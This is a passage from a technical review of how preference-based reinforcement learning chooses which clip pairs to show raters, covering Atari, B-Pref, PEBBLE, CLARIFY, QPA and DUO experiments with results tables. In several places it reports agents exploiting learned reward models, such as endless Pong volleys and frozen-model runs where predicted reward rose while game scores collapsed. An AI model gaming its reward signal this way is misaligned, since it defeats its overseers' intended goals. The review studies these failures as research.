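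Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. At those rates, a selection rule that needed a fifth fewer answers would have saved about $7 per run, less the cost of training the extra reward models.

### Asking every question at the start

The variant without online queries performed badly. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the change in the situations the agent visits during training. Answers about an untrained policy train the reward model on the situations that policy reaches. As the agent trains on the model's rewards and improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged, but the model still outputs a reward for every step and the agent maximises it.

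Pong, a table-tennis game, gave the clearest example. Some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. A plausible reason is that an untrained player misses most balls and almost never wins a point, so raters see many ways to lose a point and hardly any ways to win one. The reward model would then learn to penalize losing points but not to reward scoring them, and an endless volley avoids the penalty.

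Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a stricter test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which extended the 2017 system to nine games. They froze the reward model from their most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen models had learned from up to 6,800 answers gathered throughout training, yet the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model overrated. When raters keep answering during training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips and they can rate it lower.

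Both failures concern the pool of candidate pairs. The Pong pool contained no winning rallies, so no selection rule could have picked one, however well it estimated uncertainty.

### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second segments on the robots, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 25-step segments, or 1.7 seconds, on Atari. They also tried single steps on the robots, but would have needed significantly more comparisons to match their original results. Longer segments improved the reward model more per segment but less per frame.

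The best clip length therefore depends on what limits the rater's speed. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their response time grew roughly linearly with the length of the clip. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clip in that linear range, since a shorter one would have lost information without saving much time. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, which contained about three seconds of video.

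*SP3O* (2026), a method that trains a policy on segment comparisons without a reward model, formalizes this trade-off. Suppose a rater can watch $N$ steps in total between policy updates. Segments of length $L$ give $N/2L$ pairs, so 1,000 steps make 500 pairs of single steps or 10 pairs of 50-step segments. A rater who judges a single step has to guess what happens afterwards, and more pairs do not remove the error in that guess. Longer segments show more of the outcome, so the guess matters less, but the estimate rests on fewer pairs and becomes noisier. The best length balances these two errors.

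Longer segments look even better when the limit is the number of queries rather than viewing time. In a test with *LEMUR* on a simulated cheetah, each simulated rater answered 300 queries about segments of 1, 35 or 50 steps. Agents trained on the shorter segments learned faster at first but levelled off by about 200,000 steps, and agents trained on 50-step segments overtook them. Segment length had a larger effect than choosing uncertain pairs over random ones. But 300 pairs of 50-step segments cover 30,000 steps of behaviour, against 600 for single steps, and the test didn't count the time a human would need to watch the extra steps.

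A clip can also be too short for a person to judge. In Qbert, agents trained on simulated answers eventually performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score, but with human answers the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing, even though they had told the contractors to play it for five minutes first.

The 2018 experiments partly support that suspicion. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true reward on Qbert. Over 25 steps, the reward model trained on human answers missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but over 1,000 steps it tracked the true score well. But human and simulated answers led to similar returns on Qbert in that study, where the agents also had expert demonstrations to learn from. Short clips therefore do not necessarily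 cause failure, and the 2017 failure was a single run.

### Random selection on nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues dropped active selection and used a single reward model, with clips drawn uniformly at random. They write that they would ideally choose clips by the reward model's uncertainty, but that the ensemble estimates from 2017 "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed down the reward model's updates. They report this result in one sentence, without curves or numbers, and do not specify which games they tried or how large any difference was.

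Training ran in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and after each round the system drew new clips only from that round's behaviour. Random selection therefore already concentrated on what the policy was currently doing, which later work on the visitation distribution identifies as a main condition for useful queries. Drawing uniformly from everything the agent had ever done would have been a weaker baseline.

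Changing the contents of the pool made a much bigger difference. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate a few episodes by an expert player, so even the first clips showed competent play. Without these demonstrations, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra answers did not help on Hero. On Qbert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 answers did better than agents with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. Demonstrations made no significant difference in Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, and they hurt performance in Enduro because the expert played worse than the trained agents.

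Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs show two clips without any reward, and the simulated rater labels them equal. A selection rule that found the few pairs whose rewards differ should help most in games like these, but the pool won't contain such pairs if the agent never reaches a reward.

Ibarz and colleagues also set their scores without demonstrations beside those from 2017.

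| Game | 2018 system, 6,800 answers | 2018 system, 3,400 answers | 2017 system, 5,500 answers | 2017 system, 3,300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

The 2017 system chose its queries by disagreement and the 2018 system chose them at random, but the two also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of query selection. The 2017 system adjusted the policy directly, while the 2018 system used DQN, which estimates the value of each action. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences in scores to the change of algorithm. If they are right, the choice of algorithm can change a score by a factor of three or more in either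 direction, which would be much larger than most plausible effects of query selection.

The two 2018 columns show how noisy the scores are. When the researchers halved the number of answers, the score rose by a third on both Beamrider and Qbert. Fewer answers should not make a reward model better, so chance probably explains much of the increase. Breakout scores varied widely between runs and depended heavily on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

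Some of the variation between games has nothing to do with queries. In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that must surface for air. It never learned to surface in any set-up, because the penalty for the end of a game was smaller than the points it could earn by staying down and shooting. The agent scored 500 when trained on its learned reward with demonstrations, while the same algorithm scored 12,400 when trained on the true reward.

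### Three runs, five runs and simulated answers

The evidence against selection by disagreement comes from two closely related studies. Leike, Legg and Amodei worked on both, and both used the same reward model design for Atari. Outside support comes from Rahtz, a programmer who rebuilt the 2017 system as *learning from human preferences*. Rahtz writes in the code's notes that, in early experiments, training seemed more likely to succeed with randomly chosen clips, so the finished version has no ensemble. Rahtz does not say how many runs these experiments included.

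Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, gives a reason to be careful with such impressions. Rahtz had settings that seemed to work on the easiest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, but when he reran them three times, only one run succeeded. If one selection rule succeeds in two runs out of three on average and another in one out of three, and a researcher trains three runs with each, the worse rule will match or beat the better one in 32% of such comparisons. The Atari ablations of 2017 average three runs and the robot ablations five, too few to settle small differences on any single task. Each 2017 experiment with human answers was a single run.

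Simulated raters also leave out much of what makes a query good or bad. They never tire, and they answer confusing pairs as reliably as obvious ones. They also pick a winner when two clips differ by a single point. This can happen with nearly identical clips in Enduro, which awards points continuously, and a person would probably call those clips equal. Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward model did not fit such answers, but the agent still learned to play well from important events such as crashes.

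Human raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers in the 2018 experiments. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The raters also taught goals that differed from the game's own. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the true score does not, and the agent became passive. If selecting clips by disagreement tends to favor strange ones, as Rahtz suggests, human raters might find them harder to judge than random clips, and ablations with simulated raters could not show this problem.

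The 2017 ablations also measured only the return of the trained policy. One reviewer for NIPS 2017, where the paper was published, asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. Another thought it "highly unexpected" that agents trained on simulated answers sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward that those answers came from. Christiano and colleagues proposed that the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually precedes a reward, which makes learning easier. If so, a reward model can differ from the true reward and still train a better policy, so a higher return with random queries does not show that random queries produced a more accurate model.

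Clarke's dissertation describes experiments on small tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and moving around a grid) that tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results. Some concerned the method, such as sending too many queries at once, updating the reward model without retraining it from scratch, or estimating its uncertainty badly. Others concerned the task. Two properties, which both depend strongly on the environment, determined whether active selection beat random selection. The first is how many answers it takes to learn a good reward model, since selection can save few queries if a few random answers already suffice. The second is how often the agent produces informative behaviour, since selection helps little when hardly any clips in the pool are more informative than the rest.

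## The B-Pref benchmark, simulated raters and pairs that are hard to judge

The 2017 ablations used few runs and a simulated rater that never made a mistake. For B-Pref, released in 2021, Lee and colleagues ran each method ten times, with simulated raters that imitate some human errors. When they compared six rules for choosing queries, picking uncertain pairs worked best, even though the simulated rater called many of those pairs ties. Later studies found that people judge such pairs badly, so the benchmark result may not carry over to human raters.

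### Four tasks and six simulated raters

In two of the B-Pref tasks, taken from the DeepMind Control Suite, a simulated two-legged robot (Walker) or four-legged robot (Quadruped) must learn to walk. In the other two, taken from Meta-world, a simulated robot arm must press a button (Button Press) or sweep an object into a target area (Sweep Into). All four tasks give some reward at every step, so the benchmark leaves out the rare rewards that stalled agents in Montezuma's Revenge.

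The error-free simulated rater, called the oracle, always prefers the clip with more true reward. Each of the other five simulated raters differs from the oracle in one way.

| Rater | Departure from the oracle |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Draws its answer from the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer to 10% of queries |
| Short-sighted | Shrinks a step's reward by a factor of 0.9 for every later step in the clip |
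| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tie-reporting | Answers "equal" if the two totals are close |

The noisy rater makes more errors when two clips have similar rewards. It picks the worse clip 2% of the time when the rewards differ by 4 units and 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5. The mistaken rater picks the worse clip 10% of the time in both cases. The short-sighted rater gives about 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

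The threshold for ties and skips is 10% of the average reward that the current policy earns over the length of a clip. If the policy earns 800 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 40, and the simulated rater reports a tie when two clips differ by less than 4. Early in training, when the policy may earn only 100, the threshold is 0.5. The simulated rater therefore notices finer differences when the agent is bad at the task, and there is no reason to think that people do the same.

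Wrong answers hurt performance much more than missing ones. Lee and colleagues trained two learning methods with each rater, and both often performed poorly with the noisy rater and the mistaken rater. Training the reward model as if 10% of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, barely helped. Ties and skips did little harm, and on Quadruped they led to higher returns than the oracle's perfect answers did.

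These raters are still in use, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five departures to every query at once. But these raters all judge a clip by its total reward, and people may not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that regret predicts human preferences better than total reward. Regret measures how far behaviour falls short of the best that was possible. A robot that starts on its back and scrambles to its feet earns little reward but has low regret, while one that starts upright and stumbles may earn more reward despite having higher regret.

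### PEBBLE: exploring first and relabelling later

PEBBLE is the stronger of the two learning methods in B-Pref and the one Lee and colleagues used to compare selection rules. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) changed two things about the 2017 system in *PEBBLE*.

The first change is the period of exploration before any queries, which gives the rater more varied clips to compare. It lasts 10,000 steps, and the agent earns its artificial reward for reaching a state $s_t$ that is far from the states it has already visited,

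$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest of the stored states. An agent that keeps returning to the same posture earns little, so it learns to move in varied ways.

The second change lets PEBBLE reuse old experience. The 2017 system discarded behaviour after training its policy on it, because a reward computed by an old reward model may be wrong under the new one. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores every step and learns from it many times. Each time PEBBLE refits the reward model, it recomputes the reward of every stored step, so the policy never trains on outdated rewards.

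With 1,400 answers from an error-free rater, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer algorithm, did not match that same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more answers. On Quadruped, relabelling improved returns significantly, and exploration improved them further. The researchers also acted as raters themselves, teaching a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers and Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200.

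### Six selection rules on one task

Lee and colleagues compared random selection with ensemble disagreement, entropy, coverage, and two hybrids that combine coverage with disagreement or entropy. They trained PEBBLE ten times with each rule, using budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. The ensemble had three reward models.

Disagreement and entropy beat the other rules, including random selection. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. The paper charts these results as interquartile means with bootstrap intervals.

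Coverage may have failed because it measures distance by comparing raw states step by step. Two clips of the same gait, half a stride out of step, can therefore be far apart by this measure even though a rater would see them as identical. Lee and colleagues also point out that the measure treats a pair as different when its order is reversed, though they expect this to matter little.

All of these comparisons used one simulated robot, Quadruped, but later work has treated the ranking as general. For example, *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) states that disagreement "performs the best among all the query selection methods" and uses it for its baselines on seven tasks.

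The PEBBLE experiments had already tested three of the rules more widely. With 1,400 answers and ten runs per rule, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy beat random selection on Quadruped but did no better on Walker or Cheetah, which they called relatively simple. On the robot-arm tasks, the rules hardly differed for closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty-based rules generally did better on harder tasks. Clarke's 2019 explanation fits this pattern, since answers on a few randomly chosen pairs may be enough to learn a simple task. B-Pref concludes that the effects of design choices vary with the task.

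The timing of the queries mattered less than which queries were chosen. Lee and colleagues tried making more queries early in training, as the 2017 system did, and making more of them late. In most environments, neither schedule worked much better than making the same number in every session.

### Why uncertain pairs are often ties

Lee and colleagues counted the ties each selection rule produced on Quadruped, using the tie-reporting rater and 2,000 queries. Disagreement and entropy produced more ties than the other rules, and so fewer answers that named a winner, but the agents trained on those answers earned higher returns. The researchers expect this is because uncertain queries give the reward model more information.

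There is a mathematical reason why disagreement finds ties. Mu and colleagues proved an approximate version of it in *S-EPOA*, and a simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose each model in the ensemble estimates the difference between the two clips' rewards correctly on average, with a random error of standard deviation $s$. If $p$ is the predicted probability for the true difference and $s$ is small, the variance of the predictions is roughly

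$$\text{disagreement} \approx [p(1-p)]^2 s^2.$$

For two equally good clips, $p = 0.5$ and the disagreement is $0.0625\,s^2$. If one clip is 3 units better, $p = 0.95$ and the disagreement is about $0.002\,s^2$, thirty times smaller. The models' reward estimates are equally uncertain in both cases, but in the second their errors hardly change the predicted answer. Information gain also favors the evenly matched pair, but less strongly, because dividing by $p(1-p)$ reduces the factor from thirty to about five and a half.

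The calculation assumes that $s$ is the same for every pair. But the ensemble's errors are much larger for some behaviours than others, and the rule is meant to find pairs where $s$ is large. A pair with a difference of 3 units can still be chosen if the models' error is about five and a half times as large as for a tied pair. Selecting by disagreement therefore favours ties but does not always choose them, and the share of ties should rise as the errors become more even across behaviours.

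### What people do with similar clips

In B-Pref, a tie is a correct answer, computed from the true reward. To find out how people handle tied pairs, Mu and colleagues watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and compared their own answers with the true reward, using 60 queries for each size of difference between the clips' returns. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference got smaller.

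They then built a simulated rater that guesses at random when the difference between two trajectories is small. At the highest error setting, this rater could tell apart only 33% of the pairs selected by disagreement on Cheetah running, 24% on Walker running, 36% on Quadruped walking and 25% on Quadruped running. Half of its guesses are right by chance, so 32% to 38% of its answers were wrong, compared with 10% for the mistaken rater in B-Pref.

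This rater probably guesses more often than a real person would. It guesses when the returns of the two whole episodes are within 30% of the recent average, even if the clips clearly differ. For example, a clip of a robot falling and a clip of it walking can come from episodes with the same total return.

To avoid pairs that are hard to judge, S-EPOA first teaches the agent a range of distinct skills without any rater. It then picks pairs by multiplying a score for disagreement by a score for the difference in predicted return between the skills that produced the clips. The share of distinguishable pairs rose to 48% on Cheetah and 46% on Walker, but only to 38% and 29% on the two Quadruped tasks. S-EPOA mostly beat the baselines with the guessing rater. It also learned faster than the baselines on Quadruped running with an error-free rater, so more accurate answers cannot fully explain its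 advantage. On the same task with the guessing rater, learning skills in advance improved returns whichever selection rule followed, which suggests that the varied behaviour in the pool accounted for part of the gain.

### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu et al., 2025) uses a fixed collection of recorded behaviour instead of an agent that keeps exploring. It trains a network to represent clips as points, placing two clips far apart if the rater could choose between them and close together if the rater declined. It then favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and from those it picks the pairs with the most disagreement.

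The simulated rater skipped a pair if the two clips differed in reward by less than half the reward of an average clip, roughly five times the threshold in B-Pref. The table compares CLARIFY with selection by disagreement alone and with a baseline that does not use disagreement. Results are success rates for the robot arm and returns for Walker, averaged over six runs.

| Task | Clear answers: baseline | Clear answers: disagreement | Clear answers: CLARIFY | Result: baseline | Result: disagreement | Result: CLARIFY |
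|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a dial | 47% | 32% | 76% | 14% | 57% | 78% |
| Hammer a nail | 50% | 13% | 63% | 0.1% | 15% | 27% |
| Sweep into a target | 37% | 26% | 69% | 23% | 61% | 68% |
| Walker walking | 36% | 16% | 47% | 323 | 646 | 796 |

Disagreement sampling got the fewest clear answers on all four tasks but still beat the baseline on each, much as in the B-Pref tie result. It also beat the baseline on the five other tasks. But the baseline's scores are doubtful. In a separate test of query budgets, the paper reports baseline success rates of 57% on the dial and 61% on sweeping with the same 1,000 queries. Those are the same scores it reports for disagreement in the main comparison, so one set of figures is probably mislabelled. If the higher figures belong to the baseline, disagreement has no advantage on these two tasks.

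When Mu and colleagues picked pairs only by how likely they were to get a clear answer, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on sweeping. They suspect that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another. For example, a rater can easily compare a robot lying on the floor with one that is walking, but the tenth such pair adds almost no new information.

They also tested CLARIFY with human answers on Walker, running each method three times with 100 queries per run. The raters were again the researchers, who knew the task well.

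| Measure | CLARIFY | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |
| Pairs the raters could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |

If the last row counts only the pairs that the raters judged, 100 queries chosen by CLARIFY gave about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones, while 100 chosen by disagreement gave about 36 right and 18 wrong. There were only three runs, but the gap in returns is about three times the larger standard deviation.

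*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the motion of a robot arm to find pairs that are easy to judge. It measures how widely the gripper moves in each clip and keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement, since a clip of a motionless arm shows little about the task. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and picks the pairs whose directions differ most. SENIOR also gives the agent an exploration bonus for reaching states that are rare in its experience but common in the clips raters have judged.

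Ni and colleagues added SENIOR to PEBBLE, which chose queries by entropy, and to MRN, a later method that chose them by disagreement. The table shows success rates after a million steps, averaged over five runs, with 250 queries on the first four tasks and 1,000 on the last two.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SENIOR | MRN | MRN with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 82% | 92% | 60% | 98% |
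| Window Close | 60% | 98% | 66% | 100% |
| Handle Press | 42% | 94% | 62% | 100% |
| Window Open | 20% | 68% | 44% | 90% |
| Door Open | 60% | 80% | 38% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 52% | 84% | 52% | 96% |

These gains cannot come from easier labelling, because the rater was a program that compared true rewards without error. Ni and colleagues tested the selection rule and the exploration bonus separately, and each alone still improved on MRN. The selection rule mattered most on Door Lock and the exploration bonus on Handle Press. Clips with more movement may help by showing the reward model more states relevant to the task. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, success with their selection rule dropped sharply on both tasks they tried, so picking pairs that look distinct does not protect against errors that occur anyway.

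### Putting more varied clips in the pool

Another approach is to change query generation so that the pool contains fewer near-identical pairs. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, trained a network to predict how the environment responds to actions and used it to plan. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts their outcomes, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and samples new sequences near them. The remaining trajectories look much alike after several rounds, so pairs taken only from the last round could leave a rater comparing overly similar behaviour. Liu and colleagues therefore save trajectories from every round, including ones the planner rejected, and choose pairs from this wider pool by information gain.

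In a simple maze with 60 queries, Liu and colleagues' method reached the goal every time after 30 training episodes, while PEBBLE needed 200. On a task where a robot scratches an itch, with 80 queries, their method's average reward was −27 after 8 episodes, compared with −46 for PEBBLE after 100. These counts leave out the episodes used to train the prediction network, 1,000 in the maze and 2,500 for the robot, but they argue that many users could share one network. They did not test the wider pool separately, and their simulated rater made no mistakes and skipped close pairs, so the experiments do not show how much the pool's variety contributed.

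Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, widen the pool of clips by training several policies at once. One policy maximises the learned reward. The others also earn a bonus for reaching states that identify which policy is acting, as long as their return stays close enough to the first policy's. Each pair combines clips from different policies. With a simulated rater that answers inconsistently when two clips have similar returns, this method performed considerably better than training a single policy.

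Driss and colleagues also gave each policy its own reward model from an ordinary ensemble, without the bonus. The policies behaved much alike because the models had learned nearly the same reward. This is some practical evidence for the worry that an ensemble can miss real uncertainty.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The B-Pref result and the human studies are compatible because the information gained from a near-tie depends on who answers. Suppose two clips have true rewards that differ by 0.1, and the reward model has no idea which is better. The oracle always picks the better clip, so its answer provides one full bit of information. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$ picks the better clip 52.5% of the time, so the answer provides only about 0.002 bits. A selection rule can therefore perform well with the oracle by choosing pairs that people could not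 judge reliably.

The tie result depends on the rater honestly reporting close pairs as equal, as the rater in that experiment did, but not on this kind of superhuman ability to tell clips apart. Suppose three reward models predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for a pair whose clips are equally good. An answer of "equal" gives the models losses of 1.20, 0.69 and 1.20, which favours the correct model. If the rater instead guesses a winner, the losses are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11, or the reverse, which favours one of the two wrong models. Guesses would average out over many similar pairs, but a small query budget does not allow for many.

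Whether human raters may answer "equal" or skip, and whether they do so, matters a great deal. CLARIFY's human raters could skip, but a third of their answers to pairs chosen by disagreement were still wrong. Choosing pairs by information gain might work better, since people found those questions easier in the studies with hand-written features.

The human tests in *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* show that a rule that also seeks clear pairs does better than disagreement alone, but none of them compared disagreement with random selection. They therefore don't show whether disagreement still beats random selection when people judge the pairs and a third of their answers are wrong. On Walker, the only task where human answers trained the policies in *CLARIFY*, the PEBBLE experiments had found no advantage for disagreement over random selection even with an error-free rater.

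## Asking about what the agent does now: a navigation test, QPA and DUO

PEBBLE draws candidate pairs from stored experience, so a rater may compare clips of a gait that the agent gave up long ago. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random selection. An uncertainty-based rule selects pairs that would improve the reward model anywhere, and the model is most uncertain about behaviour that few answers cover. The current policy would never produce much of that behaviour, so answers about it make the reward model more accurate overall without changing what the policy learns next. Hu, Li and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment and propose picking pairs at random from the agent's latest trajectories.

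Hu and colleagues' misalignment explanation fits PEBBLE better than the older systems. Christiano and colleagues drew their candidates from the agent's latest behaviour, and Ibarz and colleagues drew clips only from the most recent round of training. Disagreement still did not reliably beat random selection in either study. Hu and colleagues accept that methods which train only on fresh behaviour do not have the problem. Misalignment can therefore account for only part of the mixed results, although the 2017 runs with every query at the start of training look like an extreme case of it.

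### Eight queries in a square arena

Hu and colleagues first tested the claim on a task small enough to plot. A point starts at (1, 1) and must reach (10, 10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. They trained PEBBLE with three ways of choosing queries: at random from stored behaviour, by disagreement from the same store, and from the most recent segments. Each query was a pair of five-step segments. Each feedback session had one query, and the total budget was eight queries. The first query was random in all three versions.

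Hu and colleagues then plotted the chosen segments against the area the policy was visiting at the time. Segments chosen at random or by disagreement typically fell outside it. The recent segments fell inside, and the agent that learned from them did much better. The reward it learned differed from the true one but penalised detours more strictly, which they think made it the more useful signal.

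This task suits the recency rule well. Moving closer to the goal is an improvement wherever the point is, so a rater who compares two recent clips always pushes the agent in the right direction. The size of the arena also matters, but the paper gives it as 0 to 10 on each axis in one place and −10 to 10 in another. About 80% of the larger arena lies outside the square between start and goal, compared with 19% of the smaller one, so the other two rules would have far more irrelevant behaviour to choose from in the larger arena.

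Hu and colleagues found the same mismatch on simulated robots. On two Walker tasks and Cheetah running, the segments that PEBBLE chose to query were improbable under the current policy. Restricting its pool to recent trajectories, with no other change, made the queried segments much more probable and raised the returns considerably.

### How QPA works

The full method, QPA (for query-policy alignment), changes about 20 lines of the B-Pref code.

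1. The agent acts, and the system stores each step twice, once in the full replay buffer and once in a small buffer that keeps only the last $N$ trajectories.
2. In each feedback session, the system draws pairs of segments at random from the small buffer. It trains a single reward model, so it has no disagreement to measure.
3. The system cuts 20 pairs of snippets, each 35 to 45 steps long, out of every answered pair of 50-step segments, and gives each pair of snippets the rater's original answer. It fits the reward model to the snippets and relabels all stored steps, as PEBBLE does.
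4. The policy trains on a mixture, half from the full buffer and half from the small one. Hu and colleagues call this hybrid replay. It concentrates learning where the reward model has had recent answers, and it stops when the queries run out.

The third step is a form of data augmentation that turns a few answers into many training examples. It can introduce errors because a rater may prefer a clip for its last ten steps, which a snippet can leave out.

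QPA's small buffer held 10 trajectories on most tasks, but Hu and colleagues used 30 for Drawer Open and Door Unlock and 60 for Door Open. They list PEBBLE's pool as 100 trajectories, although they describe it as the whole replay buffer. Locomotion episodes last 1,000 steps, so on those tasks QPA drew from the last 10,000 steps and PEBBLE from the last 100,000. On Walker, where feedback sessions were 20,000 steps apart, QPA's pool contained only behaviour from after the previous session. On Door Open, its pool was more than half the size of PEBBLE's, so the restriction was mild.

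### What each part contributed

QPA had a higher average score than PEBBLE and a successor called SURF on all nine control tasks, though the runs varied widely. To test the recency rule, Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from the small one. Returns on the locomotion tasks fell. They report this as learning curves, without a table, and attribute the drop to old clips showing high-reward behaviour only by chance. Because the test drew old clips at random, it doesn't show whether a good rule could find the few old clips worth asking about.

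Adding QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time showed that the restricted pool helped, but that the full gain also required hybrid replay. Data augmentation usually helped. Hybrid replay alone gave a slight improvement on some tasks, so part of QPA's lead over PEBBLE comes from how the policy trains, not the choice of queries.

A pool can also be too recent. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories on locomotion tasks. With 50, the gain on Quadruped running disappeared, but going below 10 did not always help. They suspect that segments from so few trajectories are too alike for a comparison to be informative, which is the same problem as near-ties.

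They also answered 100 queries themselves on Cheetah running, and QPA again beat PEBBLE. The robot trained on their answers ran more naturally than the one trained on the simulated rater's answers, which were based only on forward speed and so ranked a robot sliding on its back above one standing still.

None of these experiments applied disagreement-based selection to the small buffer. QPA changes the pool and drops active selection at the same time, so its success shows that random selection from a fresh pool beats disagreement-based selection from a stale one. It doesn't show whether active selection helps once the pool is fresh, a question DUO later addressed.

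### A bound on the error in the policy's value

Hu and colleagues support the recency rule with a short piece of mathematics. Let $Q^\pi_r(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, where a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its size. Let $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ be the same quantity under the learned reward $\hat r$, and $\hat Q$ the algorithm's estimate of it. Write $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}$ for the average over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Suppose that

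$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|\hat r - r| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|Q^\pi_{\hat r} - \hat Q| \le \alpha.$$

The total error is then at most the sum of two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|Q^\pi_r - \hat Q| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|Q^\pi_r - Q^\pi_{\hat r}| + \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|Q^\pi_{\hat r} - \hat Q|,$$

and $\alpha$ limits the last term. Call the other term $x$. A value is the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the value one step later, so the two value functions can differ by at most the reward error now plus $\gamma$ times their difference one step later. Averaging over the policy's visits gives $x \le \epsilon + \gamma x$, and therefore

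$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}|Q^\pi_r - \hat Q| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

The averaging step assumes that the states one step later have the same distribution as the current states, which is roughly true for a robot that keeps walking.

QPA uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so the bound is $100\epsilon + \alpha$. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no value can exceed 100. With an average reward error of $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 1$, the average error in value is at most 3. The bound does not include errors in places the policy never visits, which is the argument for asking raters about the places it does visit.

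The agent doesn't need a small $\epsilon$ to learn the right behaviour. If the reward model overrates every step by 0.1, then $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the values are off by 10, but in episodes of fixed length the agent learns the same behaviour as it would from the true reward.

The bound also covers only the current policy. To improve, the agent has to judge actions that it rarely takes, and these hardly affect the average error. If the policy takes an action 1% of the time, the model could overrate it by 100, the entire range, and add only 1 to the average error. As in the Atari experiments, raters can correct an overrated action once it appears in recent clips. But if the model underrates an action, the agent avoids it, so it does not appear in recent clips and raters cannot correct the mistake. A rule that asks only about current behaviour therefore corrects overrating much better than underrating.

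### DUO: active selection from relevant behaviour

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines a preference for relevant behaviour with active selection. It leaves the rest of PEBBLE unchanged, without hybrid replay or snippets.

DUO measures relevance by asking how likely the current policy would be to take the recorded actions. For each stored trajectory $\tau$ it computes

$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

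converts this score to a number of standard deviations above the average of the buffer, and samples trajectories in proportion to it. A trajectory two standard deviations above average is twice as likely to be drawn as one that is one above, and a trajectory below average has no chance. Old behaviour can stay in the pool if the agent would still act that way. But the score ignores whether the agent would ever reach those states. A clip of a robot getting up off the floor can score well even if the current policy no longer falls.

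DUO then pairs random segments from these trajectories and discards every pair for which all three reward models predict the same winner. For example, it discards a pair with predictions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, because all three are below 0.5. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities, which is 0.4 for predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With three models, the standard deviation is between 41% and 47% of the gap, so this ranking is nearly the same as ranking by ensemble disagreement. DUO differs from PEBBLE mainly in the pool, the discarding of agreed pairs and the last step.

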